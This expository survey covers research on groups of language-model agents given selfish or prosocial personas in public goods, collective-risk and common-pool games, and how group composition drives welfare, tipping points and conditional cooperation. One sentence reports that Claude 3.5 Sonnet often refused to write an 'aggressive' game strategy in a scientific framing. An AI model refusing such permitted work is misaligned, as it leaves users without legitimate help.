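# Groups of Language-Model Agents with Mixed Personas: How Composition Affects Cooperation

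## The games, the personas and the meaning of group composition

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, to decide what to do. Researchers place groups of these agents in social dilemmas, games where each player gains by defecting but all do better if enough players cooperate. They can also give each agent a persona, an instruction that sets its character or values, such as "selfish" or "altruistic". The group's composition is the number of agents with each persona. In a typical experiment, researchers vary the composition while keeping the game the same, and record what the group earns and how its members behave.

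Interest in these groups comes partly from the prospect of AI assistants acting for many people at once. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online service that many assistants share, each working for a different user. If too many of them use it heavily, it slows down for everyone. The assistants cannot negotiate with one another, and they act too quickly for users to approve each step. But each user controls the general instruction, which can favour the user or the whole group.

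### How a language model becomes a player

A language model takes in and returns text, so the game has to be played in text. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) uses a common setup for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player social dilemma. A standing instruction gives the agent the rules and its role. Each round, another prompt gives the history of play so far. The model replies with a short justification and one letter, C for cooperate or D for defect. A small program reads the letter and adds the result to the history for the next round.

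The persona is one more piece of that text, and its length varies widely. Willis and colleagues use a single adjective, asking for a strategy that is "altruistic", "benevolent", "collective" or "prosocial", or one that is "individualistic", "opportunistic", "self-interested" or "selfish". They call the two families Collective and Selfish, which correspond to prosocial and selfish personas. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) uses one sentence, drawn at random from eight for each type. In its fishing game, an altruistic agent might start with "Preserve the lake for future generations" and a selfish one with "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant".

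Jung and colleagues write a whole paragraph for their prosocial persona, the "Resilient Cooperator". It instructs the agent to cooperate by default, to treat an occasional defection as a mistake, to retaliate briefly if at all, and not to defect just because the game is about to end. Their other agents get no persona and follow the model's default behaviour under a prompt to get the highest total score, so the mixed groups contain no agents told to be selfish. A paragraph like this comes close to dictating a strategy, whereas a model given a single adjective has to work one out, so findings from one kind of persona may not carry over to the other.

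The studies also differ in how long the persona lasts. Gupta and colleagues treat it as a starting point. Every round, the agent chooses a fishing effort between 0 and 1 and rewrites its "personal strategy" in light of what has happened. Willis and colleagues fix the persona at the outset. Their model writes a strategy in ordinary language, a second call to the same model turns it into computer code, and the code then plays every round. The code takes the history as its input, so it can respond to other players, but only in ways the model provided for when it wrote the strategy. Running code instead of calling the model every round makes large groups practical. The researchers generated 512 strategies for each model, persona and game, and put up to 256 players in a group. However, no agent can reconsider its outlook partway through a game.

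What an agent can see also matters. In the games of Willis and colleagues, an agent learns how many opponents cooperated but not which ones, so it can retaliate against a defector only by defecting against everybody. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) instead show every player the full record of every seat.

### Three games and their payoffs

Willis and colleagues define three games in a common notation. Each game has n players and lasts r = 20 rounds. In each round, player i picks an action aᵢ, either C or D, and n_c is the number of players who pick C. The symbol 𝟏{…} equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise.

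In the public goods game each player has one unit to contribute or keep. The game multiplies the contributions by k and shares the result equally among all players, including those who gave nothing:

πᵢ = n_c·k/n + 𝟏{aᵢ = D}

In a game with ten players and a multiplier of 2, if every player contributes one unit, the pool of 10 becomes 20 and each player gets 2. If one player defects, the other nine contributions become 18 and everyone receives 1.8 from the pool. The defector also keeps its own unit, so it ends with 2.8 while the other nine have 1.8. If all ten defect, each ends with 1.

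The lone defector gains 0.8 by defecting and lowers the others' combined payoff by 1.8. The gain from defecting is 1 − k/n, whatever the others do. Willis and colleagues keep k at 2 for every group size, so this gain rises from 0.5 in a group of four to more than 0.99 in a group of 256. Agents in larger groups therefore have a stronger incentive to defect in these experiments, and any comparison between sizes has to allow for that.

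The collective-risk dilemma replaces the steady return with a threshold. If at least m players contribute, the group averts a disaster and everyone receives a benefit k:

πᵢ = 𝟏{aᵢ = D} + k·𝟏{n_c ≥ m}

Here m is half the group, rounded up, and k is again 2. With ten players, five contributors are enough to produce the benefit. They get 2 each, and the other five get 3. If only four contribute, they get nothing and the other six get 1 each. A player gains by contributing only when exactly four others contribute. A sixth contributor gives up a unit without increasing the benefit.

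Researchers first used a slower version of this game to study how groups make decisions about climate change. In the version Huynh and colleagues use, six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120 units, everyone loses their remaining savings with probability p. The group does best by exactly meeting the target when p is above one half, and by contributing nothing when p is below one half. Contributing is therefore not evidence of good judgement on the group's behalf when p is below one half.

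In the common-pool resource game the players harvest a stock S, such as a forest, that regrows. Cooperating means taking a restrained share and defecting means taking twice as much:

πᵢ = (S/2n)·(1 + 𝟏{aᵢ = D})

The harvest leaves a stock of S′ = S·n_c/(2n). This then grows to S′ + 2S′(1 − S′/k), up to the resource's capacity k, which is 4n in this game. Ten players start with a stock of 40. If all show restraint, they take 2 each, and the remaining 20 units grow back to 40. If all defect, they take 4 each, and nothing is left to regrow. The formula implies that if the same players defect every round, the stock dwindles towards zero unless more than two thirds of the group show restraint.

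### Welfare efficiency

The raw totals from these games are on different scales. Willis and colleagues therefore add up all payoffs over all players and rounds, call the sum U, and rescale it:

welfare efficiency = (U − U_min) / (U_max − U_min)

A score of 0 is the worst total the game allows and 1 is the best. In the public goods game, the total is worst when everyone defects and best when everyone cooperates. In the collective-risk dilemma, it is best when exactly m agents contribute and worst when m − 1 do, because they contribute and still miss the threshold. In the common-pool game, it is best when everyone holds back until the last round and then takes everything, and worst when everyone defects at the start.

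Suppose that some of ten players always defect, that the rest always cooperate, and that nobody reacts to anybody. Such players are rule-based agents: they follow a fixed formula and involve no language model. The definitions above then give these scores over 20 rounds:

| Players who always defect | Public goods game | Collective-risk dilemma | Common-pool resource game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
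| 2 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.00 |

The group's score depends on the number of defectors differently in each game. The public goods score equals the fraction of players who contribute, so it falls linearly as more players defect. The collective-risk score rises until half the group defects, then drops from best to worst with one more defector. The common-pool score falls steeply once the stock can no longer renew itself. These patterns are a useful baseline for the effect of the selfish share, the fraction of agents given a selfish persona. The selfish share need not match n_c, which counts moves rather than assigned personas. If a group of language-model agents departs from the baseline, some of its members are reacting to the others or not doing what their personas suggest.

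The measure adds up payoffs without showing how they are distributed. For example, a public goods group of ten with one defector scores 0.9, although the defector earns more than 1.5 times as much as anyone else. The measure also differs from what Gupta and colleagues call efficiency, which is the harvest divided by the largest sustainable harvest. On their scale, a value above 1 is a sign of overfishing.

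### Conditional cooperators and free-riders

People rarely behave like the fixed players in the table. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) ran a public goods game with 44 students in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens, and each token contributed to the common project paid 0.4 tokens to every member. Besides making an ordinary contribution, the students stated how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20 tokens. A random draw made these answers binding for one member of each group, so they could cost real money. The students played only once, which removed any reason to build a reputation.

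Half of them, 22 students, were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Thirteen, about 30%, were free-riders who entered zero in every row. Six, or 14%, raised their contributions up to a point and then lowered them, and three fitted none of these patterns. Most conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than the others' average. Fischbacher and colleagues use that shortfall to explain why contributions usually decay when people play repeatedly: each player gives a little less than the others' average, the average falls, and everyone adjusts again. They add that the speed of the decay depends on the composition of the group.

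Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 observations and again found that conditional cooperation was the most common type and free-riding was frequent. People who gave a substantial amount regardless of what others gave were very rare.

People's motives are less clear. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, found the same types when people played with computers, and proposed that some apparent cooperators had misunderstood how to earn the most. But Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told some participants which strategies maximise individual and group income, and detected no significant change in what they gave. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public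 goods game experiments*, consider the question still open, citing an experiment in which 74% of participants failed one comprehension question after passing a quiz on the game. The types seem to be a reliable description of how people play, but much weaker evidence of what they care about.

In mixed groups, the description is what matters, because conditional cooperation can make the outcome drop suddenly rather than gradually as the selfish share rises. Suppose that some players in a ten-player public goods game always defect, while the others start by contributing and continue only while at least five other players do so. With four defectors, each of the six contributors sees five others contributing, so they all continue and the group stays at 0.6. If a defector replaces one contributor, each of the remaining five sees only four others contributing. They all stop in the next round, and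 the group earns the minimum from then on. This is a tipping point, a composition at which a small change in the selfish share causes a large change in the outcome.

A prosocial persona does not determine whether a model will cooperate unconditionally or only when others do. Gächter (2007) points out in *Conditional Cooperation* that altruism in the economist's sense does not depend on whether other people cooperate, but an agent told to be "altruistic" might still give only while others do. The two kinds of player would fare very differently among selfish partners.

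### Four kinds of mixed population

Researchers use "mixed population" for at least four things. One is a group in which copies of a single model carry different personas. Because the model is the same, any difference in the agents' behaviour must come from the persona instructions or from what followed from them during play. Groups of this kind are the main subject here, and the other three serve as comparisons. The personas can be more varied than selfish and prosocial. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) describes groups of four drawn from types such as "Moralist", "Cooperator-Punisher" and "Reluctant Cooperator", which differ in their willingness to punish as well as their willingness to cooperate.

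Another kind of mixed group combines different models. *CoopEval* (2026) ran every combination of its models in the same dilemmas and told each model to maximise its own points. Huynh and colleagues drew pairs from five models to form groups of six agents, with one model supplying between one and five of the agents, and assigned no personas. Differences between agents in these groups reflect how companies built and trained the models.

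Language models can also play alongside rule-based agents. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) includes networks in which 80% of the players are language models and 20% move at random. Huynh and colleagues put one model in a group with five scripted partners that, in one version, never contribute. Because the model cannot change how the scripted partners play, this setup is a clean test of how the model responds but a poor guide to what happens when both sides adapt. Gupta and colleagues run rule-based agents in separate groups, as a benchmark for the language models.

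The last mixture combines language models and people. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) studied a similar mixture, in which each group had three people and one computer-controlled player labelled either human or AI. That player followed a programmed strategy and did not use a language model, so the experiment tested how people react to a label and a pattern of play.

Studies also differ in how finely they vary the composition. Willis and colleagues go from all prosocial to all selfish in steps, sampling 200 groups at each step. Gupta and colleagues compare groups that are all altruistic, half altruistic and half selfish, or all selfish. Jung and colleagues give the prosocial persona to none, two or all of five agents, and *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) reports on ten-player public goods games with zero, one or two "anchor" agents. Testing three widely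 spaced compositions can show that composition matters, but not whether welfare declines gradually or drops sharply between them.

This research addresses three questions. The first is how a rising share of selfish agents affects welfare, and in particular whether the decline follows the fixed-player baseline or has a tipping point. The second is whether prosocial agents keep cooperating when their partners do not. The third is whether prosocial agents have a spillover effect, meaning that their presence changes the behaviour of agents without the prosocial persona.

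The remaining question is whether variety itself helps a group. In the collective-risk dilemma, five agents that always contribute and five that always defect do better than ten that always contribute, simply because of how the payoffs add up. To establish that variety has a further effect, a study has to show that a mixed group does better than would be expected from its members' separate habits.

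## What "selfish" and "prosocial" instructions make a model do

An agent told to be selfish may still cooperate. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running on four small open models, using 20 short life stories written for the study as personas. The agents played 15 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in which "split" means cooperate and "steal" means defect. Five of the stories described self-interested people, such as a car salesman who lives on commission and always looks out for his own profit, but agents given these stories still cooperated most of the time. Two of the models, phi4 and Ministral, cooperated almost uniformly, and across all the games both players split in about 74% of rounds. The partner was always another language model with a general conversational prompt and no set strategy, and it usually cooperated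 too. The agents might have defected more against a less cooperative partner.

An agent's instructed disposition is the values assigned in its persona text, while its actual disposition is the pattern of choices it makes across the situations a game can produce. Researchers have compared the two since 2023. *Heterogeneous Value Alignment Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) used four target values, including altruistic and competitive, and measured how closely a model's choices about dividing coins matched them. In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (2023), Phelps and Russell gave GPT-3.5 altruistic, cooperative, competitive and selfish personas. Its play matched the personas "to some extent", particularly in a one-shot game of dividing money.

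A few games against one partner show only a small part of a model's disposition. Willis and colleagues have the model write its whole strategy in advance, which makes it possible to record far more.

### From an adjective to a program

The prompt contains the rules and payoffs, followed by an instruction to design, for example, a "benevolent" strategy. The strategy must cover the first and last rounds and handle many kinds of opponent. According to the prompt, the opponents come from other AI systems and share no norms with the agent. Each model wrote 128 strategies per adjective for each game, 9,216 in all.

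The model described each strategy before coding it, so it settled on a plan before dealing with programming, and a person could read the plan before anyone used it. When the code failed to run, the researchers discarded it and had the model write it again from the same description. They kept code that ran but had poor strategic logic, because a real user would get that too. The three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, are small, and the researchers ran them at low reasoning effort to save money. Larger models might interpret the same adjectives differently.

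In an earlier version of the method, different instructions sometimes produced the same behaviour. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for "aggressive", "cooperative" and "neutral" strategies for a two-player prisoner's dilemma. Under the basic prompt, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies still cooperated in 26% to 30% of their moves, depending on the opponent. Its cooperative and neutral strategies were almost indistinguishable, and cooperated with each other at least 99% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a story about scientific collaboration, but agreed when the story was about commercial engineering.

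### Testing a strategy against every possible history

Because each strategy is a program, Willis and colleagues could test it against everything its opponents might do. They used a small version of each game, with four players and seven rounds. An agent sees only how many of its three opponents cooperated, so each round has four possible results: 0, 1, 2 or 3. There is one possible history before the first round, the empty one. There are 4 before the second round, 16 before the third, and so on up to 4,096 before the seventh:

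1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 + 4,096 = 5,461

Some of the programs use chance, so the researchers ran each one 30 times for every history and recorded how often it cooperated. The resulting 5,461 rates are the strategy's behavioural fingerprint. In the averages below, the prosocial rate comes before the selfish rate.

| Model | Public goods game | Collective-risk dilemma | Common-pool resource game |
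|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% / 8% | 79% / 19% | 51% / 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39% / 14% | 70% / 22% | 33% / 12% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% / 9% | 91% / 24% | 67% / 15% |

As expected, the prosocial strategies cooperate more than the selfish ones in every case, but how much the two differ varies. Willis and colleagues measure the distance between the average prosocial fingerprint and the average selfish one, then divide it by the typical distance between a strategy's fingerprint and the average for its own persona type. In the public goods game, this ratio is 2.0 for Claude and 0.9 for Gemini. In the common-pool game, it falls to 0.7 for Claude and 0.6 for Gemini. A ratio below 1 means that strategies typically differ more from the average for their own persona type than the two averages differ from each other.

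A high cooperation rate is also not always good for the group. In the collective-risk dilemma, contributions from half the group are enough, but GPT's prosocial strategies cooperate 91% of the time.

In the common-pool game, all three models wrote "collective" strategies that were closer to the selfish family than to the other prosocial strategies. The other seven adjectives matched their own family in every model and game. An experiment that used only "collective" for its prosocial instruction would therefore have found a weaker persona effect in that game. The models' common-pool strategies seem to respond mainly to the remaining stock rather than to opponents' actions. In the later rounds, Claude's selfish strategies even cooperate more than its prosocial ones, probably because they harvest heavily early on and the depleted stock can recover only if they hold back.

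### Prosocial strategies as conditional cooperation

Most of the prosocial strategies cooperate conditionally. Willis and colleagues compare them with a simple rule that cooperates in the first round and afterwards only if at least m opponents cooperated in the previous round. Over the 5,461 histories, this rule cooperates about 75% of the time when m is 1, 50% when m is 2 and 25% when m is 3. In the public goods game, the average fingerprints of Claude's and GPT's prosocial strategies are close to the rule with m = 1. Gemini's is closest to the rule with m = 3, where a single defector among the three opponents ends cooperation.

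The programs nearest to each average show where the difference comes from. In a four-player game, Claude's program always contributes if two or three opponents did in the last round. It contributes with 70% probability if one did and 25% if none did. GPT's program contributes if at least half the group did, counting itself, so after contributing it will contribute again if at least one opponent also did.

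Gemini's program sets its threshold at n/k, the number of contributors at which each one gets its unit back. With four players and a multiplier of 2, that number is two. The program counts only its opponents, so it requires two of them to contribute, even though one would be enough to break even along with its own contribution. If fewer than two contribute, it defects, and in each later round it has a 50% chance of returning to cooperation.

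Gemini's prosocial strategies also tend to defect in the last round, more so than those of the other two models. This lowers the average substantially because 4,096 of the 5,461 histories (75%) lead up to a last-round choice. The Gemini program just described contributes in half of all cases in rounds two to six but only a quarter in round seven, so its overall average is about 31%. The rule with m = 3 makes Gemini's strategies look stricter than they are for most of a game, although they are still stricter than those of the other models.

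### How Gemini's selfish strategies can score low and still cooperate

Gemini's selfish strategies cooperate in only 14% of histories in the public goods game, yet they cooperate often when they play one another. This is again partly because the last round counts heavily in that percentage. Selfish strategies from all three models almost always defect in the last round, since the other players have no later round in which to reciprocate. A strategy that cooperated in every round except the last would score only 25%. Gemini's 14% is more than half of that, while Claude's 8% and GPT's 9% are about a third.

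The average also gives equal weight to histories that hardly ever occur in play. Suppose two strategies both contribute whenever at least two opponents did so in the previous round, but one opens by contributing and the other by defecting. Their fingerprints differ in only one entry out of 5,461. Yet four copies of the first strategy playing together contribute in every round, because each always sees the other three contributing, while four copies of the second never contribute.

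Gemini's selfish strategies are far more likely to start by cooperating than Claude's or GPT's. Willis and colleagues think this is a key reason why groups made up entirely of selfish Gemini agents can still do well in the public goods game. Groups with the same share of selfish agents therefore behave differently depending on the model. Replacing a prosocial agent with a selfish one changes less when both run on Gemini than when both run on GPT.

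### When "cooperative" meant "do not attack"

A prosocial instruction can also fail to help the group. In *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?*, Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues (2024) placed three agents running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in Commons Harvest, a game from Melting Pot, DeepMind's collection of test environments for groups of agents. The agents move around a grid and pick apples, each worth one point. Apples regrow only near other apples, so a tree that loses its last apple is gone. An agent can also fire a beam that removes another player for five steps, which is the only direct way to stop a player from stripping the trees.

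Mosquera and colleagues ran ten simulations in each of five conditions. The agents had no persona, a cooperative one or a selfish one, and in two conditions the persona came with a description of what cooperative or selfish behaviour meant in this game. Agents without a persona earned the most, followed by selfish agents and then cooperative agents. The selfish agents behaved much like those with no persona. The cooperative agents rarely attacked, and the researchers conclude that the models equated cooperation with not attacking, even when an attack may have been the only way to deal with an uncooperative player.

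All three agents in these groups had the same persona, so cooperative agents did the overharvesting in the cooperative groups. Their instruction changed how they treated one another but had little effect on how they harvested. Agents in every condition moved towards the last apple on a tree about equally often, although taking it does lasting damage to everyone's supply. It is also unclear how attacks raised earnings. They may have deterred overharvesting or given the trees time to regrow while a player was out of the game.

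The models could aim the beam sensibly when told which agent was selfish. In a separate test, the researchers told all three agents that one of them, Pedro, was selfish. The other two, which had no persona, directed 86% of their attacks at Pedro alone. The researchers did not repeat this test with cooperative agents.

Later experiments suggest that newer models are less inclined to cooperate unconditionally. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents* (Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues, 2026) tested three generations of OpenAI models in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against scripted opponents. It varied the agents' scores on the Big Five, a standard set of five personality traits, and found that agreeableness had by far the strongest effect. When the prompt gave the agent the maximum agreeableness score, describing it as highly cooperative and trusting,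 GPT-4o cooperated more with opponents that always defected or moved at random, and earned less than under any other personality setting. GPT-5's cooperation with the same opponents rose by less, so they exploited it less.

The prosocial strategies in the study by Willis and colleagues also withhold contributions when too few others contribute. GPT-4o was more lenient in *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025). When instructed to prioritise mutual benefit in a two-player public goods game, it kept its contributions steady or raised them, regardless of how its partner played. Agents in these later games can stop giving to a defector but have nothing like the beam to remove one, so the results leave open whether a current model with a cooperative persona would attack to protect a shared resource.

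### Does the persona simply name the move?

A sceptic might say that the personas in these experiments don't give the model a disposition but only tell it which move to pick: "selfish" means defect and "prosocial" means cooperate. Some results fit this view. When Sakai and colleagues set agreeableness to its minimum, GPT-4o and GPT-5 defected in every round against every opponent. One opponent played tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. In that experiment, ten rounds of defection against tit-for-tat earn 14 points, while cooperation earns 30. An agent pursuing its own payoff should have cooperated until near the end.

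However, the minimum-agreeableness prompt also called the agent highly competitive and confrontational, and constant defection beats tit-for-tat by 14 points to 9. The result is therefore consistent with a model that is trying to outscore its opponent, but also with one that responds to the persona by automatically choosing the letter for defection every round.

The same persona words produce different behaviour in different games and models, so a persona does more than name a move. Given the same four selfish adjectives, Claude's average cooperation rate is 8% in the public goods game, 19% in the collective-risk dilemma and 28% in the common-pool game. Given the same four prosocial adjectives in the public goods game, Gemini cooperates 39% of the time and Claude 68%.

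Behaviour can also change for reasons unrelated to the persona. Long and Teplica paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, told both to maximise their own payoff, and let them contribute up to 10 points a round. Each model contributed about 3 points more when told it was playing against itself than when told it was playing against "another AI agent". In a second experiment with reworded prompts, the difference shrank to about half a point or less. The rewording may not be the cause, because the researchers also stopped asking the models for reasons and stopped reminding them each round whom they were playing.

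Some of the variation comes from tendencies that a model has before it receives a persona. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) reports that models fell into two types, egoistic and altruistic, and that this division held across all its prompt variations. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) used scenarios whose payoffs favoured a "Tragedy" outcome over a "Green" one. Qwen models without personas could settle on the Tragedy outcome, while Llama and Mistral models chose Green with or without personas. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) suggests that its players may have had a prosocial leaning that instructions could not fully override, though it also offers their constant communication as a possible explanation.

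Variation between models does not by itself prove that they infer what a persona implies, since each model might have its own habitual response to each word. A model could also match "prosocial" to "Cooperate" without using the payoffs, because the prompts of Willis and colleagues call the two moves "Cooperate" and "Defect".

Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, avoided such labels by calling the moves X and Y. They used the Centipede Game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take or pass a pot of money. Taking ends the game and gives that player 75% of the pot, while passing increases the pot and hands the decision to the other player. In one version, both players get nothing if the last player passes.

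The researchers gave eight models the social value orientations of real participants. Social value orientation is an angle calculated from six choices about dividing points with another person, and it is higher for people who give more weight to the other person's payoff. Each prompt listed one participant's six choices and told the model to act accordingly. Models with more prosocial profiles were generally less likely to take, except on the final turn of the version of the game that could end with nothing, where passing would have hurt both players. There the probability of taking stayed above 80% and rose slightly as the profile became more prosocial. This reversal would not have occurred if the models had treated a prosocial profile simply as an instruction to pass, so they must have connected the profile to the payoffs at least to some degree.

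The profiles brought the models' play closer to that of the human participants, but many models kept their characteristic behaviour. Without a profile, GPT-5.1 always passed in a version of the game that ended with an equal split, whereas GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, always took from the third turn onwards.

Saponara and colleagues also had the models make the six choices without an assigned profile, to test whether they had preferences of their own. The answers shifted when the researchers reversed the order of the options or asked the model to predict a person's choice instead of making its own. The answers also had no detectable relation to how the models played the Centipede Game by default. The models could follow an assigned preference but showed little sign of having a stable one of their own.

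## Group welfare as the selfish share rises

Replacing one of ten prosocial agents with a selfish one can reduce a group's welfare by a tenth or by more than three quarters. The selfish agent's own defection explains only the smaller loss. Any further loss depends on how the other nine agents respond and on whether the game rewards every contribution or gives rewards only once contributions reach a threshold.

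### A straight line and a cliff

In the public goods game with ten players and a multiplier of 2, each contributor gives up one unit and adds two to the pool, so the group gains one. With n_c contributors the group's total for the round is 10 + n_c, which runs from 10 to 20. Rescaling gives:

welfare efficiency = (10 + n_c − 10) / (20 − 10) = n_c / 10

On the fixed-player baseline, efficiency therefore equals the prosocial share, and every extra selfish agent costs the group 0.1.

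The result changes if the prosocial agents are conditional cooperators who, as in the earlier example, continue only while at least five others contribute. Six of them sustain a score of 0.6, but five give up after the first round. The group then scores 0.5 once and 0 in the remaining 19 rounds, for an average of:

(0.5 + 19 × 0) / 20 = 0.025

The fifth selfish agent therefore lowers group welfare by 0.575, nearly six times as much as each of the previous four. The agents' threshold determines where this drop occurs. If every prosocial agent needs T other contributors, cooperation lasts as long as the group has at least T + 1 prosocial agents.

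### Agents with different thresholds

Agents with the same persona may still have many different thresholds, where a threshold is the number or proportion of others who must join in before an agent does. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, worked out what follows from such differences, using a riot as the main example. In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and the riot grows until everyone has joined. Replacing the person with threshold 1 with someone with threshold 2 leaves the crowd almost identical, but the riot then ends with a single rioter.

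Granovetter describes the process with one equation. Let r(t) be the proportion of the crowd rioting at time t, and F(x) the proportion whose threshold is x or lower. Then:

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

The riot stops growing when F(r) = r.

In a public goods group the chain reaction can run the other way, because prosocial agents usually start by contributing. Take ten prosocial agents, the first of which needs no other contributors, the next one, the next two, and so on up to nine. Without any selfish agents, each sees nine others contributing and they all continue. Now let an agent that always defects replace one of them:

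| Agent replaced | Response of the other nine | Contributors at the end | Efficiency over 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one that needs nine others | All continue | 9 | 0.90 |
| The one that needs five others | Four drop out, one per round | 5 | 0.55 |
| The one that needs no others | All nine drop out, one per round | 0 | 0.225 |

In the last row, each of the nine remaining contributors sees eight others, so the agent that needs nine stops contributing. The other eight then each see seven others, so the agent that needs eight stops, and so on until no contributors are left.

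The selfish share is 10% in all three cases. If the selfish agent replaces a member at random, the group is equally likely to end with any number of contributors from zero to nine. The average of 4.5 contributors is a moderate loss, but some groups collapse completely and others barely change. A smooth curve of average welfare can therefore hide sharp drops in individual groups.

Macy and Evtushenko, who later revised the model, credit Granovetter with shifting attention from people's average interest in collective action to its distribution. Granovetter also warned that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". For example, the group in the last row ends with nobody contributing, even though nine of its ten members were willing to cooperate under the right conditions.

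### The composition sweep in the public goods game

Willis and colleagues measured how welfare changes with composition in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 players. For each composition, they drew 200 random groups from strategies that a single model had written in advance, and averaged the groups' welfare efficiency. They propose that developers run this test before releasing a model. At a minimum, a group with a prosocial majority should do well, and ideally welfare should decline gradually as the selfish share grows.

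In the public goods game, welfare in Claude and GPT groups collapses when the prosocial share falls to about 40%, rather than declining gradually. GPT groups with a selfish majority score close to the minimum, which means almost every agent defects in every round. Gemini groups maintain good welfare even when every agent is selfish.

Willis and colleagues infer that Claude's and GPT's prosocial strategies generally keep contributing as long as a significant minority of their opponents do, and they see weak support for this in the behavioural fingerprints. The conditional-cooperator model above is therefore basically right for Claude and GPT, but it assumes that selfish agents always defect, when many of the selfish strategies sometimes cooperate.

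The two GPT programs nearest to the average for their persona show how much this matters. The prosocial program keeps contributing as long as at least half the group does. The selfish program defects in the first two rounds. It then starts contributing if at least half its opponents did so in both rounds and the number has not fallen, and it always defects in the last round. Following both programs through a ten-player game gives the last column of this table:

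| Prosocial agents out of ten | Everyone follows a fixed move | Prosocial agents need five others, selfish agents always defect | GPT's two programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.925 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With five prosocial agents, the five selfish ones contribute from round 3 to round 19. The group makes 185 of 200 possible contributions, for a score of 0.925. With four prosocial agents, nobody contributes after the first round. Selfish agents hardly reduce welfare until they outnumber the prosocial ones, when it falls almost to zero. The drop comes at a slightly higher prosocial share than the 40% in the sweep, so some of GPT's other prosocial strategies probably keep cooperating with fewer contributors.

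The same exercise fails for Claude, because it predicts a gradual decline in efficiency as the prosocial share falls, while Claude's actual groups collapse. Claude's typical prosocial program still contributes some of the time when few opponents do. Its typical selfish program defects in the first two rounds and the last. In between, if at least two opponents contributed, it contributes with a probability close to the share of the group that did. In a large group with 40% prosocial agents, these rules should bring the number of contributors back up within a few rounds, giving an average efficiency of about 0.8. The figure is about 0.7 with 30% prosocial agents and 0.5 with 20%.

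The explanation must lie in Claude's other strategies. Willis and colleagues chose the typical programs by their behaviour in four-player games. With three opponents, Claude's selfish program contributes at most half the time, but in a large cooperative group it nearly always contributes. A program that is typical of its persona in a group of four can therefore be unusually cooperative in a group of 256. A developer who inspected only this pair of programs would miss the collapse.

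For Gemini, the opening move may matter more than the assigned persona, because even an entirely selfish group can have a tipping point that depends on how many members start by contributing. Gemini's typical selfish program defects in the first round, but other selfish Gemini strategies contribute. In later rounds, the typical program keeps contributing if it at least broke even on its last contribution, which happens when at least half the group contributed. If it defected in the previous round and at least half the group contributed, it contributes with a probability equal to that share. Suppose ten selfish agents all follow these rules after the first round. If five open by contributing, the others soon join them and the group scores about 0.9, despite the defections in the last round. If only four do, all four stop and the group scores 0.02.

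### Too much cooperation in the collective-risk dilemma

In the collective-risk dilemma with ten players, a threshold of five and a benefit of 2, reaching the threshold gives the group 20 units in total. Each player who does not contribute also keeps one unit. The group's total in a round is therefore 30 − n_c with five or more contributors and 10 − n_c with fewer:

| Contributors | Group total | Efficiency |
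|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 14/19 = 0.74 |
| 5 | 25 | 19/19 = 1.00 |
| 4 | 6 | 0/19 = 0.00 |
| 0 | 10 | 4/19 = 0.21 |

Each contributor beyond the five needed to meet the threshold wastes one unit and lowers efficiency by about 0.05. If the group drops from five contributors to four, it saves one unit but loses 20. Below the threshold, further defection raises welfare slightly because fewer players contribute for no return.

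The sweep largely follows this pattern. All three models do best when about half the group has a prosocial persona, and groups with a larger prosocial share contribute more than they need to. High welfare requires about 40% prosocial agents with Claude, about 45% with GPT, and about 50% with Gemini. If selfish agents never contributed, a group would need at least half its members to be prosocial to reach the threshold, so some of Claude's and GPT's selfish agents must be contributing.

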